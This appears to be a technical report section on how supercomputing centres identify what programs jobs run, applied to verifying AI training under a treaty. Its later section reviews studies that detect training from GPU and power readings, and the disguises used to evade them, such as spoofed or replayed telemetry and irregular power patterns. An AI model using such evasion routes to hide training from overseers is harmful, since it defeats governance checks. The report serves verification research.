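The Swiss center recorded more about each run than ARCHER2 did. Its original library-tracking database stored little about a run beyond the user, the executable, the job number and the date. In October 2012, Robinson and Stringfellow added the start and end times, the project account, the full launch command, the number of cores the job had reserved and the number it used, and whether the program was static or dynamic. The expanded database also had a field for the application's name, which they expected support staff to fill in from their own knowledge.

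With these fields, staff could explain patterns that would have been puzzling in the scheduler's log. On Piz Daint, then brand new, 59% of jobs ran on between 33 and 64 nodes. Further queries showed that a large block of 62-node jobs came from one user, who was running a self-compiled copy of CP2K with 16 processes on each node. The center could work all of this out from its own database, without asking the user.

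A center can also lose coverage when its vendor changes the software, as the Swiss center did. Its first Cray machine, installed in 2005, logged every launch command in full. Cray's operating system for a later model lacked this feature, and staff could no longer easily answer basic questions such as how many times a program had run in the past month. Cray put the launch commands back into the system logs in 2011, but connecting them to particular users would have required a complicated set of scripts. An ordinary software update could disrupt a treaty's record-keeping in the same way, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what to do if that happens.

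### How honest users end up with the wrong label

Generic file names are the most obvious problem, though their frequency varies. Programs named "a.out" used 1.5% of core-hours on Triolith but only 0.1% of node-hours on ARCHER2. NSC's analyst found VASP easier to recognize than other packages because the names of its program files always began with "vasp".

As in Turner's example of a command in front of the program, Blue Waters' list of applications by memory use includes "numactl", a utility that controls which processors and memory another program uses. The scientific code it launched ran under that name. Debugging tools can hide program names too. ARCHER2's September table has a row for Arm Forge, which programmers use to find faults in other programs, but the row does not indicate which programs those were. Scripts cause the same problem. On the Swiss machine Tödi, 2% of launches started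 a shell script, which could have started any program.

When a job runs many programs, the center has to pick one. Simakov and colleagues used the launch record where they had it. Otherwise they counted the processes listed on the job's nodes by name and chose the most common name that was not on a list of routine commands, such as the one for copying files. They say this typically finds the main calculation. It could fail for a job that starts thousands of short helper programs around one long-running program, because the helpers would outnumber it.

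The label "charm++" in the same study refers to a framework for writing parallel programs, so, like "Python", it does not identify an application. The molecular simulation program NAMD is built on charm++, so some of the use under that label may be NAMD's.

Default settings distort the records of compilers and libraries. On Tödi, 69% of users had built programs with Cray's compiler, compared with 28% on the center's main machine, Rosa. Tödi loaded that compiler automatically, whereas Rosa's users had to choose one. Robinson and Stringfellow suggest that this default partly explains the difference, as does the compiler's support for GPU programming. Cray's system also added some libraries to the build command whether or not the program needed them, so the tracking database recorded only the libraries that the linker put into the program.

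None of these problems explains most of the unmatched names, however. Simakov and colleagues had patterns for 188 applications, and estimated that 80–90% of their "uncategorized" jobs ran code that users had written themselves, while only 10–20% ran known applications that the patterns had missed. By that estimate, perfect patterns would have identified at most about 48,000 of Stampede's 238,929 uncategorized jobs, raising coverage from 57.6% to at most 60.4%.

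The name of a private code means nothing to an outsider. The center could learn that a program called "solver3" belongs to a research group, but would still need the group to explain what it does. High coverage on a scientific machine depends on hundreds of people running the same few dozen packages. But the big AI developers write much of their own training software, so a Verifier should expect the workloads it cares about most to usually run private code.

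It is also risky to assume that unidentified use resembles identified use. Turner made this assumption in 2015 to estimate that programs using MPI accounted for more than 95% of all use on the UK machines. It was safe enough for MPI, because nearly every large scientific program used MPI at the time. It would be less reliable for estimating what the programs were for, because unidentified use comes largely from programs that are missing from the identified group.

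### Nobody has published an accuracy figure

All of the percentages above measure coverage. None of the centers' reports gives attribution accuracy.

Simakov and colleagues come closest with their estimate for the uncategorized jobs, but it covers only how often the patterns missed a known application, not how often they gave a job the wrong name. The estimate came from a statistical model, not from asking users or examining their programs. Gallo and colleagues had trained the model to recognize applications from performance readings, using the existing labels as the correct answers, so it would have learned any errors in those labels.

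Staff at the centers get a list of the names that match no pattern but no list of those that match the wrong one, so wrong matches are more likely to go undetected. For example, a pattern that matched "vasp" anywhere in a name would also count a script called "plot_vasp_results", making the total for VASP slightly too high. Turner planned in 2015 to ask research communities whether the reported use was what they expected. This would be a sensible check on the totals for widely used programs but would be unlikely to reveal errors in individual jobs.

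A center could measure the accuracy of its labels fairly easily. Staff would pick job steps at random, with probability proportional to node-hours, and then ask the users what they had run or inspect the programs. If they checked 400 labeled steps and 95% of the labels were right, the standard error would be √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labeled node-hours were wrong, because with a 1% error rate the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

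Even if the program names were 99% accurate, a verifier could miss a large job. One percent of the node-hours that ARCHER2 assigned to named programs in September 2026 is about 31,000, enough to run one job on 1,024 nodes for 30 hours.

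## Experiments in identifying what a job runs

Anyone can rename a program file, so researchers have looked for evidence of a program's identity that is harder to change. Some used measurements of how a job behaved, such as how much memory it occupied, and others used the contents of the program file. Most report identifying around 90% or more of their test cases correctly. But they mostly tested programs they already had examples of, run by people who had no reason to disguise them.

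The studies of behavior share a basic design. The researchers start with past jobs whose programs they know, or think they know. They use most of these jobs to train a classifier, a statistical model that finds patterns linking the measurements to the program names. They then use it to identify the program each remaining job ran from the measurements alone, and count how many answers match the names they already had.

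### Recognizing programs from their behavior

Gallo and colleagues used the performance readings in XDMoD to identify which applications jobs ran on Stampede. They trained a classifier on 100,000 of the jobs that name matching had identified and tested it on another 100,000, which ran 20 applications. It classified 97% of the test jobs correctly. Memory use and a few measures of processor activity were the most informative. Five such measurements were enough for about 90% accuracy, and network traffic added very little.

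The classifier was much better at recognizing some programs than others. According to the study's table of errors, it recognized about 99% of VASP jobs but only 77% of jobs labeled "Python", the lowest rate among the 20 programs. VASP jobs made up a third of the test jobs, and in 38% of its roughly 3,300 mistakes the classifier labeled another program's job as VASP. The average of 97% therefore depends heavily on a few popular programs, and a Verifier looking for a rare program could not rely on it.

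The classifier always has a best match among its 20 applications, even for a job that ran none of them. It also estimates the probability that the match is right, so the researchers could set a threshold and leave any job below it unclassified. At a threshold of 90%, the classifier still named an application for over 85% of the test jobs.

They then ran the classifier on the 714,209 jobs whose applications could not be identified from Stampede's records. At a threshold of about 0.8, it assigned an application to at most about 20% of these jobs. Even if every assignment was correct, the share of jobs with an identified application would have risen only from 58% to about 66%. Nobody could check the assignments, because these jobs had no labels to compare them with.

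Because few of the unlabeled jobs resembled a known application, Gallo and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort jobs into 12 broad kinds of work, such as astrophysics and molecular dynamics. Accuracy on the known jobs was again 97%, but the classifier could place only slightly more of the unlabeled jobs than before.

The classifier worked well on jobs that the center could already identify by name but badly on the rest, which is discouraging for a Verifier.

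Other machines and measurements can also give worse results. In *Detecting and Identifying Applications by Job Signatures in HPC Systems*, Li, Cook and Chen used only power, memory use and instructions per clock cycle. Their data covered over 18,000 jobs from April and May 2021 on Cori, a supercomputer at NERSC, and included only jobs whose names clearly identified a program. Their classifier did best on WRF, a weather model, and worst on NWChem, a chemistry program. They concluded that its performance was "not always good for certain applications".

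### What "unknown" can mean

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018), in *Taxonomist*, ran cryptocurrency miners, a well-known misuse of scientific supercomputers, to see if they could detect them. They collected 721 measurements from every node every second on Volta, a 52-node machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. For each measurement, their tool calculates 11 statistics over the length of the job, such as the average and the highest value. It has a separate classifier for each known application. If no classifier's confidence reaches 75%, the tool labels the job "unknown".

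The researchers trained Taxonomist on 11 benchmarks, small programs that imitate typical scientific work, and it told them apart almost perfectly. They then ran a password cracker and five cryptocurrency miners, with the miners in a test mode that kept them off the real currency networks. Taxonomist labeled nearly all of these runs "unknown", which the researchers counted as correct.

Taxonomist also labeled as "unknown" nearly all of the 58,366 jobs that 28 users had run on Volta over six months of ordinary use. This too counted as correct, since the tool had learned only the benchmarks. The miners and legitimate research therefore ended up in the same category, and an alarm for every "unknown" job would have flagged nearly all of the users' ordinary jobs as well as the miners.

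A center could shrink the "unknown" category by training Taxonomist on its legitimate programs, but it would need labeled runs of each one. On ARCHER, about a fifth of the use came from programs that staff had no patterns for. Users would also keep introducing new programs.

The threshold is a compromise too. The researchers tested it by leaving one benchmark out of the training data at a time. Taxonomist usually labeled the missing program "unknown", but it tended to confuse two programs called BT and SP, which solve similar equations in similar ways. A higher threshold would make such mistakes rarer, but above 0.9 the tool began to label programs from its training data "unknown" when they ran with new input.

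### Checking a job against its stated identity

Checking a declaration is easier than identifying a program without one, because the Verifier only needs to decide whether the job behaved like the program the Prover declared. Two studies from 2020 were aimed at a similar use. Both used logs from Mira, a 49,152-node machine that Argonne National Laboratory operated until the end of 2019.

Liu, Lewis and colleagues, in *Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility*, described each job step by seven numbers, including the share of run time spent on communication between processes, operations per second, and how often the step read from memory. They trained a classifier on 70% of 127,585 job steps from 2018 and tested it on the rest. It labeled each step as one of the 20 most common executables or "other", and was right 99.5% of the time. One proposed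 use is to check that what people run resembles what they said they would run when they applied for computing time.

The seven numbers came from logging tools that users could switch off, so Lewis, Liu and colleagues tried 12 hardware counters instead in *Log-Based Identification, Classification, and Behavior Prediction of HPC Applications*. These are counts the machine itself keeps of events such as failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory, and several tools can read them. Accuracy was almost as high, at 99.1%. They suggest that auditors could use the method to check independently that a project was running the kind of program it had received time for.

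These scores are even higher than the one for Stampede, but they probably overstate how well the method would work for an auditor. Both studies split the job steps at random, so runs by the same person could end up in both the training and test data. When Liu and colleagues plotted the job steps by similarity, the clusters matched user names as well as program names. The classifier may therefore have relied partly on how each person usually runs jobs.

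The labels are a bigger problem, because they were executable names. The classifier had learned to predict what a user called the file, so if someone had chosen a misleading name, reproducing it would have counted as a correct prediction. *Characterize and Classify HPC Applications Using Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues, 2019), an early abstract from the same project, explicitly assumes that jobs with the same executable name are runs of the same application. This was presumably true for most of Mira's users, but an auditor would be looking for the exceptions.

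Both studies were also limited by their data, which came from Autoperf, a tool that recorded only about 22% of the job steps on Mira from 2016 to 2019. It missed programs that didn't use MPI, and anecdotal evidence suggested that some of the heaviest users had turned it off because they thought it would slow them down. An auditor could read the hardware counters without Autoperf, but neither study tested this on the other 78% of job steps.

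Neither study included an impostor, meaning a program run under another program's name. The errors on Stampede suggest roughly what a test with impostors would find. The classifier identified 100 of 17,337 jobs that ran the simulation program NAMD as VASP. So if users had renamed NAMD to "vasp" and changed nothing else, a check of behavior would have missed about 0.6% of those jobs. Quantum ESPRESSO is more similar to VASP, and the classifier identified 7% of its jobs as VASP. About 1.3% of the genuine VASP jobs would have failed the check.

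A program's behavior should therefore reveal most simple renaming, at least when both programs are familiar. Someone who also changed how the program behaved would be harder to catch.

### Recognizing the program file

A program's behavior depends on its input and the machine, but its executable file stays the same between runs. A center can also examine the file before the job starts.

The usual way to recognize a file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single bit of a file gives it a hash that looks unrelated. A center can use these hashes to recognize an exact copy of a program, but not a new version or the same version built with a different compiler.

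A fuzzy hash stays similar when the file changes slightly. SSDeep, a common tool for calculating fuzzy hashes, cuts the file into pieces, calculates a short hash for each piece, and joins these together. It chooses where to cut based on the file's contents, so if someone inserts a few bytes near the start, the later cuts move along with the contents and only the pieces near the insertion change. If the pieces had a fixed length, every piece after the insertion would change too.

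To compare two files, SSDeep counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one fuzzy hash into the other. It converts this number into a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). For example, the lists of function names in two versions of the program OpenMalaria scored 79.

Security researchers use fuzzy hashes to find variants of known malware. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) tried them on scientific software in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*. They collected 5,333 program files, belonging to 92 applications, that staff had installed on a cluster at the University of Basel. They calculated three fuzzy hashes for each file: one for the raw contents, one for any readable text inside it, and one for the names of its functions and variables. A classifier then compared the hashes with those of known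 files. The hash of the names was by far the most useful, probably because programmers seldom rename functions between versions, whereas the raw contents change every time someone rebuilds the program with different settings.

The classifier labeled 89% of the test files correctly. The researchers had kept 19 of the 92 applications out of the training data to see how it handled unfamiliar programs. It correctly labeled 75% of the 852 files from these applications "unknown" and gave the rest, about 210 files, the wrong application's name. A few of these mistakes were harmless. The program AUGUSTUS was in the unfamiliar group, but other versions of it were in the training data as "Augustus". A higher threshold would have caught more of the unfamiliar files but also labeled more of the familiar ones "unknown".

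The files in this study were easier to identify than those a Verifier would encounter. Center staff had installed all of them, and none was malicious. The study also excluded files without a list of function names, which the method needs. Programmers often remove this list to save space, and sometimes to make a program harder to analyze. The method also can't distinguish between programs that run through Python or a shell script. Malware researchers have more experience with people who alter files to avoid recognition. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) reviews several kinds of similarity hashing and concludes that none is effective at detecting evasion.

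### SIREN: one unnamed program on LUMI

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that collected fuzzy hashes from real jobs. Like XALT, the tool uses preloading, but it also hashes the program file and the lists of libraries, compilers and software packages involved. The team installed it on LUMI, a large European supercomputer in Finland, where users could switch it on for their own jobs.

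Twelve people did so between December 2024 and March 2025, out of about 200 who use LUMI in a typical month. They ran 13,448 jobs, but one person submitted 11,782 of them, and those jobs ran only standard system commands, such as those for creating and deleting files. Of the 2.3 million processes that SIREN recorded, only 9,042 came from programs in users' own directories.

The researchers labeled these programs by matching their file names and paths with known software, much as ARCHER2 does. This worked for all but one program, which appeared in three jobs. They compared its hashes with those of the labeled programs, and the best matches were all copies of ICON, a climate and weather model. Its shared libraries supported this match, since they included libraries for common climate data formats and one from a European climate modeling project.

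The closest copy of ICON scored 100 on all six comparisons, including the raw contents of the file, so the unnamed program was effectively the same file in another place. An ordinary cryptographic hash would probably have identified it too. The more distant matches are better evidence for fuzzy hashing. Six copies of ICON scored 0 for the raw contents, but the tool could still connect them with the unnamed program because they scored 82 for the function names and between 69 and 85 for the readable text. This ability would be useful on LUMI, where one volunteer had run 175 different versions of the ICON program file.

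One success is not enough to calculate an accuracy from, and the researchers acknowledge gaps in what SIREN records. It does not record static programs or anything inside a container. Its initial labels are file names, so it can show that an unnamed program resembles something called "icon", but other evidence is needed to establish what that program does. For Python, it records the packages a script imports and a fuzzy hash of the script, but not the libraries or compilers behind it. The volunteers also do not represent LUMI's users, and people with something to hide would presumably not have volunteered.

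A Verifier could use fuzzy hashes to check whether a Prover was still running a program the Verifier had already examined, even after small updates. A private program that resembles nothing in the collection would only get low scores.

### Why accuracy on known programs does not carry over

In most of these tests, the correct program was among the labels the classifier could choose. For an unfamiliar program, the only correct label is "unknown". Whether the classifier chooses it depends on how closely the new program resembles the ones it was trained on, which is hard to predict from its accuracy on VASP or NAMD.

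Researchers can estimate the error rate on unfamiliar programs by leaving some programs out of the training data, as Ates et al. and Jakobsche et al. did. But the programs they left out were well-known benchmarks and scientific packages. These may not be typical of the private codes that make up most of a center's unidentified use, and they are certainly not typical of programs designed to look like something else. To measure accuracy on those programs, a researcher would need labeled examples, and if a center had enough of them, the programs would no longer be unfamiliar.

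This would be a serious limitation under a treaty. A Verifier could train a classifier on the programs that AI developers use today, but developers change their software constantly, so some jobs would be classified as "unknown" simply because the developer had improved the code.

### When prohibited jobs are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 jobs at a data center are prohibited, and that a classifier catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the permitted jobs. It will flag 97 prohibited jobs and 0.03 × 99,900 = 2,997 permitted ones. Only 97 of the 3,094 flags, or about 3%, are correct.

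In general, if a share *p* of jobs is prohibited, the classifier detects a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *f* of the permitted jobs, the proportion of flags that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the result depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. In the example, the Verifier would need to reduce the false-alarm rate from 3% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be right. Increasing the detection rate from 97% to 100% would make almost no difference.

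*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier that detects AI training on GPUs with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. In the paper's tests, 97% of the classifier's flags were right, because training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs. If only one job in a thousand were training, about 3% of its flags would be right.

If all 100 prohibited jobs were among the largest 3% of jobs, a Verifier could ignore the rest and get 97 hits with only 87 false alarms. Alternatively, it could apply a second test to flagged jobs of any size. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 94 prohibited jobs and 90 permitted ones would remain flagged. The mistakes would probably not be independent, though, since a job unusual enough to confuse one classifier may well confuse another.

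How much the false alarms matter also depends on how a Verifier follows up on each flag. It could read a log file for each of 3,000 flags, but it could not send an inspector for each.

### Attempts to fool the classifiers

None of the researchers who worked with scientific programs tested whether their method would still recognize a disguised one. The cryptocurrency miners in the Taxonomist study came closest, but nobody had altered them to behave like scientific programs. In 2026, researchers did test disguises in three studies conducted with AI agreements in mind. Instead of identifying the program, they tried to determine only whether the hardware was training a model or doing something else, such as inference (running an already trained model).

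Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they invented disguises that exploited the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise, some designed by studying earlier versions of the classifier. To simulate a disguise that a regulator had never seen, they trained the classifier on 19 families and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy in these tests was 92%, but the detection rate was below 90% for five of the families.

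They argue that the regulator has an advantage because training requires extra computation that a disguise can rearrange but not eliminate. During training, a computer first runs the model forward and then works backward to calculate how to adjust it, and the backward part takes about twice as much computation as the forward part.

The weak point is that the readings come from the operator's own hardware. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a built-in feature of the chip prevents tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that without such protection, an operator could report invented readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. They clamped a probe, which an inspector would own, around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and measured changes in the current ten million times a second.

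Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which made training between 28% and 69% slower. Their classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. It was much less reliable on the fourth until they added a rule based on a feature of training that this disguise did not hide. But they wrote the rule after seeing where the classifier failed, which a regulator facing a new disguise could not do. Unfamiliar models were less of a problem than unfamiliar disguises, since the classifier still recognized familiar disguises well on models that were new to it.

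In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose a meter on the whole facility's power supply, which would avoid putting a probe on each of thousands of GPUs. In a large training run, the chips repeat the same steps in unison, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it drifts and needs only two meter readings a second. The researchers tested the method on simulated data.

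| Study | Measurement | Detection without disguise | Disguises tested | Detection of the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the GPU itself | 98.9% of training runs, with 3.1% false alarms | 20 families | 43% at worst |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU's power cable, for 5 seconds | 97% accuracy on unseen models | 4 | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |
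| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on a facility's power supply (simulated) | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | 8 | 27% at worst in 5 minutes, at least 87% over a day |

The last row shows how much a Verifier can gain by watching a run for longer. Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried, only one could defeat the method. It made the rhythm extremely irregular, and it worked much better against five minutes of observation than against a day. The 87% detection rate comes with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per run. If 100 of 100,000 runs were prohibited, the method would catch 87 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be right. In small training experiments, an operator who used the disguise also needed between 93% and 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

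These results are more encouraging than any from the scientific centers, partly because the question is simpler. Training has physical features that are hard to hide, whatever the program is called and whoever wrote it. But a Verifier who knows that a data center is training a model still doesn't know which model it is or whether the Prover declared the run.

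## What the records show about machine-learning jobs

An AI agreement would mostly concern jobs that train or run neural networks, and these are particularly hard to identify from a scheduler's log. Researchers usually write them in Python, so the log often shows only the name of the language, as in ARCHER2's "Python" row.

The packages a script imports (the ready-made code it loads) are better evidence. Most researchers who work with neural networks import PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two best-known packages for building and training them. A center that records imports can count many of its machine-learning jobs, but it is likely to miss some of the longest training runs.

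### How NERSC records imports

*Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer* (Thomas, Stephey and colleagues, 2021) describes how NERSC tracked Python use on its Cori supercomputer, with a method adapted from Blue Waters. When Python starts, it runs an optional file called "sitecustomize" if it finds one, and NERSC put its own version of this file on every compute node. The file tells Python to call a reporting function when the script ends. The function checks Python's list of everything it has loaded to see which of about 50 packages are on it. It then sends those names to a central database, along with the user, job number, number of nodes and script path.

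The method works on copies of Python that users installed themselves, which is essential because only 5% of the jobs that used Python ran the center's own installation. It also works inside NERSC's containers, where SIREN records nothing. To check for lost messages, staff ran test jobs that imported the listed packages and exited. They submitted these a few dozen times a day, and no messages were lost between October 2020 and May 2021. A Verifier could use the same test to measure how often a Prover's logging system loses records, as long as the Prover couldn't tell the test jobs from the others.

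More data is lost before any message is sent, because the import record, like XALT's end record, is never written if the scheduler kills the job at its time limit. Thomas and colleagues confirmed with users that this affects neural-network training in particular. Some people submit chains of dozens of training jobs, each continuing where the last one stopped, and if every job hits its limit, the whole chain is missing from the data.

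*NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) found that jobs that reached their time limit used 25% of NERSC's node-hours in 2018. *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that such jobs accounted for a similar share, 26–27%, of the running time of machine-learning jobs on Lisa, a Dutch national cluster. A record made only at exit could therefore miss around a quarter of machine-learning computing, and probably a larger share of long training runs. A center could instead record each import as it happens, but this would interfere more with users' programs.

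Users can also opt out by changing one setting. Whole collaborations tend to do this together, often because the script that sets up their shared software overwrites the setting. The missing users are therefore not a random sample. New packages are also missing until staff add them to the list. Thomas and colleagues suggested recording every import for a random 1% of jobs to estimate what the list leaves out.

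The records can also overcount use. As Thomas and colleagues put it, "Importing a package is not the same as actual use". Staff wrote to people who appeared to be running Dask, a package for spreading work across many processors, on 100 nodes or more. Several replied that they weren't aware of ever having used it. In one case that staff looked into, another package had apparently loaded Dask without the user's knowledge.

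Two trackers on the same machine can also produce different job counts. In *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer*, Papka (2025) compared XALT with a simpler import tracker on Argonne's Polaris. XALT recorded nearly twice as many jobs. Some of the difference may come from jobs without Python, which only XALT records, but the simpler tool also missed some Python jobs. But with XALT on, a script that imported 95 libraries took 6.1 seconds (47%) longer to load them.

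### What NERSC counted

Austin and colleagues prepared their analysis to help NERSC choose its next supercomputer, NERSC-10. About a quarter of jobs in 2018 used Python, but those jobs used only 4.2% of node-hours. Two projects that shared a framework called PSI accounted for 85% of the Python jobs' node-hours, and all other Python jobs together used 0.6% of the node-hours on the system. PSI uses Python to manage data and coordinate several compiled simulation programs, so much of the computing in its "Python" jobs was probably done in other languages.

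Containers grew from 1.1% of use in 2014 to 8% in 2018, mainly because of projects that analyze data from experiments.

The machine-learning packages TensorFlow, PyTorch (listed as "Torch"), Keras and scikit-learn together still made up less than 0.3% of the "NERSC workload" in 2017. The slide gives no unit, but it is probably node-hours, because elsewhere in the same slides ten programs make up "50% of workload" and their listed shares of node-hours add up to 49.6%.

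The small share partly reflected the hardware, since NERSC's main machines at the time had no GPUs. Antypas (2020) reported that users of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) accounted for more than 75% of compute hours on Cori-GPU, a small test system. That figure includes all of these users' hours, some of which may have gone to other kinds of work.

### Where the thirtyfold figure comes from

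A more recent and more widely circulated figure comes from *Inside NERSC at Berkeley Lab* (Wolf, 2026), which reports that the number of unique users importing PyTorch and TensorFlow at NERSC has grown more than thirtyfold since 2017. Wolf wrote it for ClearML, whose software NERSC uses, and credits NERSC's own workload analysis and user survey.

The figure apparently comes from *AI Software Usage at NERSC*, a set of slides by Farrell, Subramanian and Bhimji (2024). They report growth in unique users of "more than 30x since 2017", based on import tracking, and over 1,000 PyTorch users between May and November 2024. The vendor's figure is therefore real, but it was 18 months old when Wolf repeated it.

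NERSC staff gave two lower figures earlier in the same year:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | Under 0.3% in 2017 | Four packages' share of the workload, probably in node-hours |
| Antypas | Over 75% in 2020 | Deep learning users' share of hours on a small GPU test system |
| Farrell (2024), in *Enabling AI for Science at Scale on the Perlmutter Supercomputer* | 10 times in five years | AI users, as of March 2024 |
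| Harrington (2024), in *AI for Science at NERSC* | 20 times since 2017 | Deep learning users, as of September 2024 |
| Farrell and colleagues | Over 30 times since 2017 | Unique users, as of December 2024 |

The number of users is unlikely to have grown by half between September and December, so the last two figures probably use different definitions or periods. The thirtyfold figure may also overstate growth. Antypas's chart of growth from 2017 counts people who used the copies of the software that NERSC had installed. If the thirtyfold figure compares a count like that with a later count of imports, some of the increase comes from better detection, because import tracking also counts people who installed their own copies. If there were somewhat more than 1,000 users in 2024, thirtyfold growth means there were only a few dozen in 2017.

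For an AI agreement, the bigger limitation is that all three growth figures count people. A thousand researchers who each train a small model on one GPU would matter less to a Verifier than one team with thousands of GPUs. Farrell reports that a weather model at NERSC trained on about 4,000 of the roughly 7,000 GPUs in Perlmutter, the center's current flagship machine. A count of users would not distinguish that project from a student's coursework.

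Wolf also writes that about 32% of NERSC's projects have "learning" in their descriptions, up from 4% in 2018. This figure is based on what researchers told the center they planned to do, so it is closer to a survey than to a record of use.

### How other studies decided which jobs to count

Studies that compare machine learning with other work have to label the jobs first, and they have done this in very different ways.

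*Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter* (Cankur, Austin and Bhatele, 2025) searched the command that submitted each job for 18 keywords. Some, such as "pytorch" and "tensorflow", are fairly reliable signs of machine learning. Others, including "training", "deep", "detection" and "activation", could easily appear in other kinds of research. If the search matched parts of words, "bert" (the name of a language model) would also match a folder named "robert". A command that just submits "run.sh" matches nothing, even if the script trains a neural network.

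Cankur and colleagues' data covered 345,154 jobs on Perlmutter's GPU nodes between August and December 2023. Jobs with a machine-learning keyword in their names were more likely than the rest to keep their GPUs busy at least 70% of the time, but also more likely to leave them almost idle. They also used their GPUs more steadily. These differences seem plausible, but they describe only jobs whose owners chose revealing names. The data also included only jobs that completed normally, so it probably left out the chains of training jobs that Thomas and colleagues worried about, too.

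Chu and colleagues used a simpler rule on Lisa, which had 338 nodes, 51 of them with GPUs. They counted every job on a GPU node as machine learning and every other job as "generic". Staff had used XALT to check which libraries the jobs loaded, and concluded that over 90% of jobs on the GPU nodes were machine learning. But one of the libraries the paper gives as an example is CUDA, Nvidia's general software for programming GPUs. Many simulation programs also use CUDA, so the true share may be lower.

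By this rule, machine learning accounted for 9% of jobs submitted, 17% of running time and 39% of energy. The energy share was much higher partly because of how the study defined the two groups. The processors and GPUs in a typical GPU node on Lisa had a combined power rating of 1,330 watts, compared with 125 watts for a node without GPUs. Any kind of job that ran on the GPU nodes would have tended to use more energy.

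The same rule would have failed badly on Perlmutter, where it would have labeled every job in Cankur and colleagues' data as machine learning. Of those jobs, 61.5% used the GPU's double-precision circuits, which do the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations often need and neural networks rarely do. The rule was more reasonable on Lisa, because its GPUs were sold mainly for gaming and workstations and are much less suited to that kind of simulation.

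Tensor cores are the parts of an Nvidia GPU designed for the matrix multiplication in neural networks, but their use doesn't separate the two groups either. On Perlmutter, 16.4% of jobs used tensor cores together with double-precision circuits, twice the share that used them with single precision. Standard mathematics libraries can use tensor cores automatically, so a physicist may run a simulation on them without knowing it.

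Imports are probably the best of these labels because they depend on the code a job loads, not on its name or where it ran. A good check would be to apply all three rules to the same jobs and ask a sample of users what their jobs were doing.

### Recognizing neural networks from GPU readings

Once a center knows that a job is training a neural network, it may be able to find out which kind of network. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released a public dataset for testing this. They ran 3,430 training jobs on an MIT cluster with two GPUs per node and labeled each job with the network it was training. The 26 labels were all variants of ten well-known designs for images, text or graphs.

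The challenge was to identify the network from about 60 seconds of data from one GPU. The data covered seven measurements, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the GPU was, each sampled 540 times. The best of the researchers' own classifiers was right 93.0% of the time on data from the middle of a job. Always guessing the most common network would be right for about 7% of jobs. That classifier used only how much each measurement varied and how the measurements varied together, and ignored the order of the samples. The best scores were about 91% on minutes chosen at random. The best score on the first minute was only 83.2%, perhaps because jobs spend that time loading data, which looks much the same for every network.

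Several classes were different-sized versions of one design, such as VGG11, VGG16 and VGG19, which have 11, 16 and 19 layers. The readings therefore contain some information about a model's size, at least when the classifier was trained on runs of the same model.

However, the scores may be too high. Many of the 3,430 jobs used several GPUs, so together they produced about 18,000 sets of readings. If the researchers split these sets at random rather than by job, a classifier could have been trained on readings from one GPU and tested on readings from another GPU in the same job.

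The task was also easier than a Verifier's. Every labeled job was a training run, so the results don't show whether the classifiers could distinguish training from inference or from a simulation. All the networks in the test were standard designs that the classifiers had been trained on, just as most of the experiments with scientific programs tested only familiar programs.

### What an import can establish

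If the tracker works and nobody has tampered with it, an import record can establish that a job loaded PyTorch, but not that the job was training a model, because people also use PyTorch for inference. Other packages can give hints. For example, importing vLLM, a package for running trained language models, suggests inference, but developers also use it during some kinds of training to generate text for the model to learn from.

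NERSC is one of the best-instrumented scientific centers, but it had to survey its users to learn whether their AI projects train models from scratch or start from existing ones. This distinction would matter a great deal in an AI agreement. In NERSC's slides, Farrell and colleagues use the survey's just over 200 responses to report that most of the projects train from scratch.

The import record does not contain the size of the model either. Combining it with the scheduler's log gives an upper limit on the amount of computing, which is the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time and the peak speed of each GPU. Suppose a job imports PyTorch and runs on 512 of Perlmutter's A100 GPUs for a week. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for the arithmetic commonly used in training, so the job can have performed at most

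512 × 604,800 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 9.7 × 10^22 operations.

A common approximation is that training a language model takes 6*ND* operations and inference takes about 2*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed. With 9.7 × 10^22 operations, the job could have trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, or one with 70 billion parameters on 230 billion tokens. It could also have run inference with an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 690 billion tokens. All three would leave the same import record and entry in the scheduler's log.

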